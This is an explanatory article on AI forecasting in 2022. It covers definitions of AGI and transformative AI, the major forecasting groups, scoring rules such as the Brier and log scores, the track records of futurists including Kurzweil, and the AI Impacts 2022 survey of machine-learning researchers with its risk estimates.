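# AI forecasting in 2022: methods, track records and disagreements

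## What was being forecast in 2022, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating, usually in probabilities, when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and what will follow. In 2022, some forecasters surveyed AI researchers, some pooled the estimates of volunteers on forecasting websites, some extrapolated the growth of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and some built explicit models of how much compute human-level ability might require.

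Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, compared the best-known forecasts of human-level or "transformative" AI in a literature review. The years by which they gave a 50% chance of it ranged from about 2040, for the forecasting site Metaculus and the analyst Ajeya Cotra, to beyond 2100, for models built on historical base rates. Part of this spread was real disagreement, but the forecasters were also predicting different events, and Epoch AI warned that its averages mixed them.

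### Four kinds of target

Forecasters in 2022 aimed at four kinds of target, which differ most in how soon anyone can check the answer.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the quickest to settle. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, and a forecaster can predict either the best score on a given date or the date when a system will pass a threshold. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise (MMLU)?* (2020) is a question of the second kind. Named milestones are particular feats, such as an AI system exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game "Montezuma's Revenge" after less than 100 hours of play. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents also predicted when particular occupations would be fully automated. Milestones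 leave more room for argument over whether a demonstration counts, but most milestone questions do get an answer.

Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right about when human-level or transformative AI would arrive. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere points out that nobody can improve on such questions through many rounds of predicting and checking. He adds that habits that work over a few months, such as expecting less change than the news suggests, may be bad ones over thirty years.

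Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score them, and if no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 5% and one who said 0.1% can both claim to have been right. The stated probabilities can also be inconsistent. AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and asked another group how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second question covers a special case of the first, so its probability cannot be higher, yet its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. AI Impacts offered two possible explanations, noise between the groups and the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

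So nearly all the evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from benchmarks and milestones, while most of the interest is in the other two targets. Any trust in a forecast date for human-level AI has to be based on how well forecasters have done on easier questions.

### What "AGI" meant in different forecasts

AI Impacts asked its respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. This standard is very demanding, since a single occupation that machines could not yet do better and more cheaply would delay the date. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used a less demanding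 standard, asking about machines that can do "every or almost every" task that humans can. AI Impacts considers much of the data from the two surveys not directly comparable for this reason.

Transformative AI (TAI) is a standard of impact. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave a rough definition: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed one, with three ways to qualify:

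- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" (TAI) to be a looser term than AGI or HLMI. A system that greatly speeds up science might transform the world and still be useless at most jobs, so TAI, as he defined it, should usually arrive before either. The looseness also makes the term harder to interpret. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions and finds it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Luke Muehlhauser,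 in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers imagined something much too small because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution".

One way to make the term less vague is to tie it to a statistic, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a survey of people who had just taken part in its forecasting tournament. It defined TAI as any scenario in which world real GDP in some year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the 78 superforecasters who answered (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI a 3.8% chance. The institute's TAI is a harder target than AGI, whereas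 Karnofsky's is an easier one, so comparing two TAI forecasts requires checking how each forecaster defined the term.

Metaculus had two questions on general AI. The easier one began life as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* and later took the more modest label "weakly general AI". A single unified system must do four things:

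- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, in which the solver works out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn "Montezuma's Revenge" within the 100 hours of play.

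According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, the harder question requires, among other things, a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Hadshar notes that on 31 October 2022 the median on Metaculus was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, a twelve-year difference due to the definition alone. Both questions were still open in July 2026, when Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the easier one, almost unchanged, and October 2032 for the harder one, about eight years earlier than before.

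Other forecasters used different tests for AGI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) dated it to the first system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who has access to experts. A system could already run half the economy and still fail this test if a clever judge identified it as a machine, while a system that passed could cost too much to employ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Sempere reports that a colleague counted at least five such operationalizations (wordings precise enough to settle) of "human-level AGI".

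### The forecasting bodies

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, began as a project of Katja Grace's and grew into a seven-person team, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, published Karnofsky's definitions and the most detailed models of when transformative AI might arrive, because it wanted to know how urgently to fund work on AI risk. Epoch AI measured the trends in compute and data that such models use.

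The rest relied mainly on human judgment. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people submit probabilities and dates. It publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and for this period it also published a second aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records. Hypermind, a French company, runs prediction markets and prize contests, including one on future benchmark scores. Samotsvety is a small team whose members had done well on Metaculus and in forecasting competitions; eight of them contributed to its AGI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another.

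What these people could have known depended on the month in which they answered:

- 29 March 2022: DeepMind researchers publish the Chinchilla paper, which finds that training data should grow in proportion to the size of a language model. Earlier work had recommended slower growth in data.
- 4 April: Google announces PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
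- 6 April: OpenAI presents DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions.
- 12 June to 3 August: AI Impacts collects its survey responses.
- 30 June: Google announces Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training in mathematics, whose benchmark score lands far above the forecasts.
- August: Cotra moves her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.
- 31 October: XPT forecasters make their last updates.
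- 30 November: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

The AI Impacts survey and the XPT both closed before ChatGPT's release, so it would be unfair to mark them down for not taking it into account. Their forecasters could, however, have considered that spring's releases. One XPT team noted that the median on Metaculus' easier question had already moved six years closer during 2022. Samotsvety's forecast dates from January 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey ran from November to February, so those forecasters had slightly different information.

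### Distributions and calibration

A probability distribution over the years in which an event might happen conveys much more of what a forecaster believes than a single date does. It is often shown as a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The median is the year the curve crosses 50%, and a 90% credible interval runs from the year it crosses 5% to the year it crosses 95%. The XPT superforecasters, for example, had a median of 2060 and a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120 for a system that would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. The interval extends further after the median than before it, as is usual in this field, because only the earliest possible date is limited.

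Forecasts with nearly the same median can give very different probabilities for particular dates. In Epoch AI's review, which filled some gaps by fitting curves to the published figures, the Metaculus and Cotra medians are one year apart. Yet Metaculus gives 29% by 2030 and Cotra gives 15%, while by 2100 Metaculus gives 83% and Cotra gives 97%. For someone deciding what to do before 2030, the 2030 probabilities matter much more than the median.

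A distribution also implies conditional probabilities that the forecaster may not have noticed. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2040. A commenter calculated that if it has not arrived by 2036, these figures imply a 23% chance that it arrives in the next four years, because 15 of the remaining 65 percentage points fall in that period. The commenter thought this rather high.

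Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* gives the example of someone whose 30% predictions come true about 30% of the time. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI is a single event, so a forecaster's calibration on AGI has to be inferred from other subjects. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others, for example by giving every event in a set a 30% chance when 30% of them happen.

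### Scoring rules

The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. That is better than picking probabilities at random, which averages 0.33 according to Metaculus's analysis of its own AI questions.

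The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she reports 70%. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

That 0.21 also shows why a Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. Sempere cites a study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead scored 0.07. A forecaster who knew only that such changes happen about 8% of the time, and said 8% every time, would do as well (0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.07). To compare forecasters fairly, you need scores on the same questions, or at least a baseline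 for each set.

Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. After 49 quiet years, a forecaster who always said 2% has a total penalty of 49 × 0.0004, or about 0.02, while one who always said 0% has no penalty. If the disaster comes in the fiftieth year, the totals become about 0.98 and 1.00, so the forecaster who recognized the risk scores only slightly better than the one who ruled it out.

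The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In the version where lower is better, it is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 70% for an event that happens scores 0.36, while an uninformed 50% scores 0.69. A forecaster who says 90% and is wrong scores 2.30, and one who says 99% and is wrong scores 4.61, whereas the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Saying 0% for an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

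For dates and other quantities, the log score uses the height of the forecaster's distribution at the true value. With the permitted range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an uninformed forecast that spreads probability evenly has height 1 everywhere and scores −ln(1) = 0, while good forecasts score below 0. Because only the height at the true value matters, a forecaster who put nearly all the probability on 2031 gets no credit for being close if the event happens in 2032.

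The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give such credit. Let F(x) be the forecaster's cumulative curve on the rescaled range. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

where o is the outcome and 1{o ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. This amounts to turning the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible date ("will it have happened by x?"), taking the Brier score of each, and averaging. If the range is 2020 to 2040 and a forecaster is certain of 2030, an event in 2032 costs her two years out of twenty, or 0.10. An even spread scores between 0.08 and 0.33, depending on where the outcome falls, and averages 1/6 if outcomes are themselves evenly spread. On the 88 settled AI questions of this type in Metaculus' analysis, the even spread scored 0.172, close to that theoretical value.

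Forecasters change their minds while a question is open, so Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance for one month and 90% for the next two, and the event happens, their Brier score is (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.09.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be partly scored before AGI exists. A forecaster whose median is 2060 may also give a probability that AGI arrives by 2030, and that probability can be scored at the end of 2030. But by late 2026, only the earliest years covered by each 2022 forecast can be checked, and those years held little of the probability.

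### Inside and outside view

A forecaster can estimate a new start-up's chance of success by starting with how often start-ups succeed, which is called the outside view. The inside view, to follow Sempere's version of the example, involves dividing the path to success into steps and estimating the probability of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one comparable start-up in ten succeeds. The founder estimates an 80% chance of a working product, a 60% chance of customers if the product works, and a 70% chance of funding if the customers come. Multiplying these gives 34%, more than three times the base rate. The founder may know something that the base rate doesn't reflect, or she may have left out the steps at which start-ups usually fail. Choosing a base rate is also difficult, because start-ups, new businesses of every kind and the start-ups of one's friends all succeed at different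 rates.

AI forecasters in 2022 were divided in the same way between inside and outside views. One XPT team traced its members' disagreement to this division. Members with early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had not come true. In Epoch AI's review, Cotra's inside-view model of compute has a median of 2052, and the leading outside-view model has a median beyond 2100. Samotsvety's dates became much earlier between September 2022 and January 2023, and Epoch AI attributed much of the change to the group's move from outside-view to inside-view models.

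## Predictions by individual experts and futurists

The oldest way to forecast AI is for one well-informed person to name a date or describe the future. Computer scientists were already doing this in the 1950s, and the failure of their forecasts later became an argument for distrusting any near date. XPT forecasters who gave late dates made this argument, pointing to some 75 years of optimism that had not come true.

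### How wrong the early forecasts were

Muehlhauser (2016) tested this argument for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He found one period of real over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

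Some of the most quoted predictions are less reliably sourced. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and a colleague who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The reporter also claimed that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

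Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, since Simon went on to list jobs, such as face-to-face services, that people would keep because their comparative advantage there was greatest. This defence only partly works, because comparative advantage can leave some jobs to people even when machines are able to do all of them. Simon's claim about what machines could do still looks far too early.

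Other experts were less optimistic. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser judges largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI papers contained no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

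In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, estimated when computing systems would reach adult human level. Of these, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years (figures are rounded). Fifty years had passed by 2022, so the majority who expected it within that time had been too optimistic, while the other 42% could still prove right.

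After about 1973, few experts publicly discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. One collection of published predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on when computers might match the brain's estimated computing power. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that it was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, while warning one another against overclaiming.

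The history contains one clear episode of failed optimism about human-level AI, led by a few prominent people. That is some reason to be cautious about confident predictions that such AI will arrive soon, but a much weaker reason than 75 years of consistent errors would be.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

A more specific version of the complaint is that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We’re Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date if a source had collected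 several opinions.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). This was the most common range in both groups, but about two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it, so it is an exaggeration to say that experts always predict AI in 16 to 25 years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They rejected the law because only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

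Their most pessimistic finding was that expert predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and also much like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. They took this as a sign that recent predictions might suffer from the same biases. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so the failed group could not include more distant dates. With only 15 cases, a similar spread is also little evidence that newer predictions will fail.

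Armstrong also used only the median expert's forecast from each survey, so a survey of dozens of scientists counted the same as one journalist's guess. The sample was narrow as well. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from this collection and found that 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for an institute with ties to the futurist circle had assembled the original collection. Muehlhauser thought people from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

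Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting the dates experts give for human-level AI, based on psychological research on expertise. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they quickly learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is not a repeated task, and forecasters don't quickly learn whether they were right.

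Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a project will take if it only needs more work, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the insight needed to solve a famous open problem. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers were as fast as the brain, which treats AI as grind. Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often gave no reason to think new ideas were unnecessary.

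An expert can partly overcome these problems by splitting up the question, building a model and making nearer-term predictions to test it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including Dreyfus's critique and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment.

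### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Another way to judge long-range forecasting is to look at how well people have predicted technology and society in general. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser also commissioned a study, but found it difficult to learn much from any of this work.

Vague wording often made forecasts hard to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Others that year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Graders could disagree about whether that came true, depending on whether they count a chess computer or require broader intelligence. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people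 in 2000, but researchers checking this could not find figures for exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. The difficulty of their predictions is usually unclear too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of political forecasting by giving people a fixed list of possible answers, so he knew how well random guessing would do. A free-form prediction such as "people will live under the sea" has no obvious baseline of this kind. Finally, most organizers of long-range exercises had no plan to check the results, so participants had little incentive to be accurate.

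### The 2022 dispute over futurists

In 2022, two writers reviewed the record of past futurists and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to answer a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future if one doesn't select those famous for being right. Karnofsky chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had made many predictions in their non-fiction but were famous for their stories.

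He asked the consultancy Arb Research to do the scoring. Its staff collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction they could find. They sorted the predictions into three groups (right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss) and rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so the scorers usually filled in the author's average time horizon. The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous and near-miss group when he calculated the share that was right. The last column shows the share with that whole group counted as wrong.

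| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, group left out | Share right, group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to read documents. He was wrong to expect ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. On the predictions that the scorers considered difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong.

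Karnofsky called Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), was slightly less favorable, describing the writers as neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky argued that the three had put very little effort into their predictions, whereas recent forecasters of transformative AI had spent thousands of hours on evidence and counter-arguments. He thought the recent forecasts would be good enough to take seriously even if they were no better than the three writers' predictions.

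Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, gave a much harsher assessment. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, the inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon had the highest score, 10%. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* shared Luu's article on the Effective Altruism Forum that September and presented it as a reply to Karnofsky and Arb.

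Some of the gap comes from how the two sides treated near misses. Luu left out ambiguous predictions but counted near misses as wrong, so under his rule the three writers' scores would fall between the last two columns of the table. That would lower Asimov's score by at most nine points, leaving it far above 10%.

Vague and easy predictions also affect the score. Arb's scorers gave full marks to a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have scored it, because a claim that something may happen is true whether or not it happens. He also would not have scored a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, because it only extends an existing trend. Removing such predictions reduces the number of successes without adding any failures. Luu also said he would have marked as wrong quite a few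 other predictions that Arb counted as successes.

Even so, Luu accepted that the three novelists would score significantly higher than his futurists after a correction for near misses. The remaining gap is therefore partly due to who made the predictions. His futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. He contrasted them with some Microsoft executives of the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions about the software industry right. He concluded that accurate forecasts come from deep knowledge of a subject. That may be true, but he picked Yegge and the executives from memory because they had done well, which he admits could bias the comparison. Yegge was also mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

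Luu was also unimpressed by Karnofsky's point about modern methods. He wrote that good forecasters state probabilities, but that attaching a probability to a weak model does not make it accurate.

Neither set of scores is much help in judging forecasts of when AI will arrive. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were difficult, about what technology could do, and tied to a definite date. Of those 25, the scorers marked 11 right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous or near misses. That is a respectable result for off-the-cuff guesses, but the sample is small and the difficulty ratings depend on the scorers' judgment.

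### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the futurist most closely associated with early dates for AI, and estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with him, arrived at 86% by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct, or 7%. Several of the correct predictions were low-risk, such as that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. The bold ones failed, including a 2001 claim that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year annually.

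Karnofsky relied on two projects in which volunteers used a five-point scale from true to false to rate predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For the predictions about 2009, "true" and "weakly true" together were about as common as "false" and "weakly false". For those about 2019, unfavourable ratings outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all ratings were plain "false". Karnofsky judged Kurzweil's record to be somewhere between mediocre and fine.

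Luu objected that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so the total of all their ratings was meaningless. He averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019 and found that only 3 (3%) were "true", compared with 12% of the individual ratings. But averaging moves predictions that raters disagree about towards the middle of the scale, and it also reduced the share rated "false", from 52% to 30% (32 predictions). His 3% is therefore no more neutral than the 12%. Under either method, Kurzweil was wrong about 2019 much more often than he was right.

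Forecasters with a low hit rate can still be informative if readers discount their confidence. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate, according to a 2002 assessment that Karnofsky cites. Muehlhauser had called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as 90 to 95% sure of what they wrote. Karnofsky replied that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true.

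### A scenario for 2022 to 2026

Most of the predictions above were isolated statements. In a scenario, the forecaster writes a connected history of the future, so that each year has to follow from the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI-risk researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published one called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its main claims were:

- 2022: The big AI companies replace GPT-3 with models of similar size that are trained on images as well as text. Many are fine-tuned as chatbots, which are fun but erratic.
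- 2023: The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Excitement is enormous and investors fund many start-ups, though most of the new applications do not work yet.
- 2024: Companies train nothing much bigger, with the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the excitement fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls.
- 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Developers now care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer.
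- 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work and excitement returns, but world economic growth has not sped up.

Kokotajlo also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories.

By the end of 2022, two of these events had happened, both earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and in November Meta presented Cicero, a system that ranked in the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league. Simon and Good had made the opposite mistake, predicting events too early.

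The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the scenario in April 2025 and judged it almost entirely right. The errors he listed were those two dates and the predicted wave of AI propaganda, which he thought had not happened. He was not a neutral grader, because he was introducing *AI 2027*, a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo. A stricter grader would also mark down the claim that excitement would fade in 2024. But the predicted shift towards longer thinking was specific and far from obvious in 2021, and it had begun by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

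Cowen's warning about selection also applies here. People still discuss this scenario largely because it did well, and one success does not show how often equally careful scenarios turn out wrong.

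## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid the selection problem with Kokotajlo's scenario because their organizers choose forecasters by a rule, before anyone knows who will be right, and publish the failures along with the successes. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers between June and August 2022, using almost the same questions as a survey it had helped run in 2016.

### How the 2022 survey worked

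AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It randomly divided these researchers between its own survey and one that another group was running, then searched for their email addresses. It wrote to about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, so AI Impacts could cover many topics without making the survey too long. Questions about dates came in two formats. Some respondents gave the number of years within which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. AI Impacts discarded answers that made no sense, such as a probability that fell as the number of years rose.

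When forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They were supposed to ignore the possibility that a world war, for example, would delay AI, so their dates should be somewhat earlier than they would have been without this condition.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to the three numbers given by each person who answered the HLMI question. Gamma distributions are lopsided, with a long tail to the right. The height of the curve t years after the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ), where k controls the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis.

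Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 years and 90% within 70 years. A curve with k = 2 fits these answers well, and for k = 2 the chance that HLMI has arrived within t years has a simple formula:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) e^(−t/θ)

With θ = 18 years, F(10) is 10.7%, F(30) is 49.6% and F(70) is 90.0%, all within a percentage point of the respondent's answers. The formula also gives probabilities for years the respondent never considered, such as 31% by 2042 and 97% by 2122.

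AI Impacts then averaged the respondents' curves, giving each equal weight. Suppose a second invented respondent answers 30, 100 and 230 years, which a curve with k = 2 and θ = 60 fits closely. The average of the two invented respondents' curves reaches 50% after about 52 years, in 2074, when the first curve is at 78% and the second is at 22%. This is earlier than the average of their medians, 65 years. The average of all the actual respondents' curves reached 50% after 36.6 years, in 2059.

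Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so a fitted gamma distribution cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Otherwise, the choice of curve seems to matter little. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed data from the 2023 survey and found that more flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast. Combining people's curves by their median instead of their mean changed it a lot, but he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

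### What the respondents expected

The 2059 date combines forecasts that differ widely. When AI Impacts presented the 2023 results, it plotted individual respondents' curves as thin lines around the combined one and noted that people "disagreed a lot". Adamczewski's most confident recommendation was to show this range alongside the main result. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a wide combined curve comes from researchers who are each unsure or from confident researchers who disagree.

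AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of technological improvement, such as a tenfold increase, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

Respondents also answered questions closer to their daily work, estimating how much less AI would have progressed if one of its inputs had grown more slowly. The median answer was 25% less progress with half as many researchers over the past decade, 35% less with half the funding, and 50% less with half the progress in algorithms or half the effort on training data. The largest reduction, 60%, was for computing hardware becoming 5 times cheaper instead of the actual 20 times. Researchers thought cheaper hardware had mattered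 more than the size of their own profession, which gives some support to forecasts based on compute.

### The risk figures

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows the mean answers in three surveys. The 2023 means come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
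|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three surveys. In 2022 the mean was much higher than the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities. A quarter of respondents said 0%, and 48% said at least 10%.

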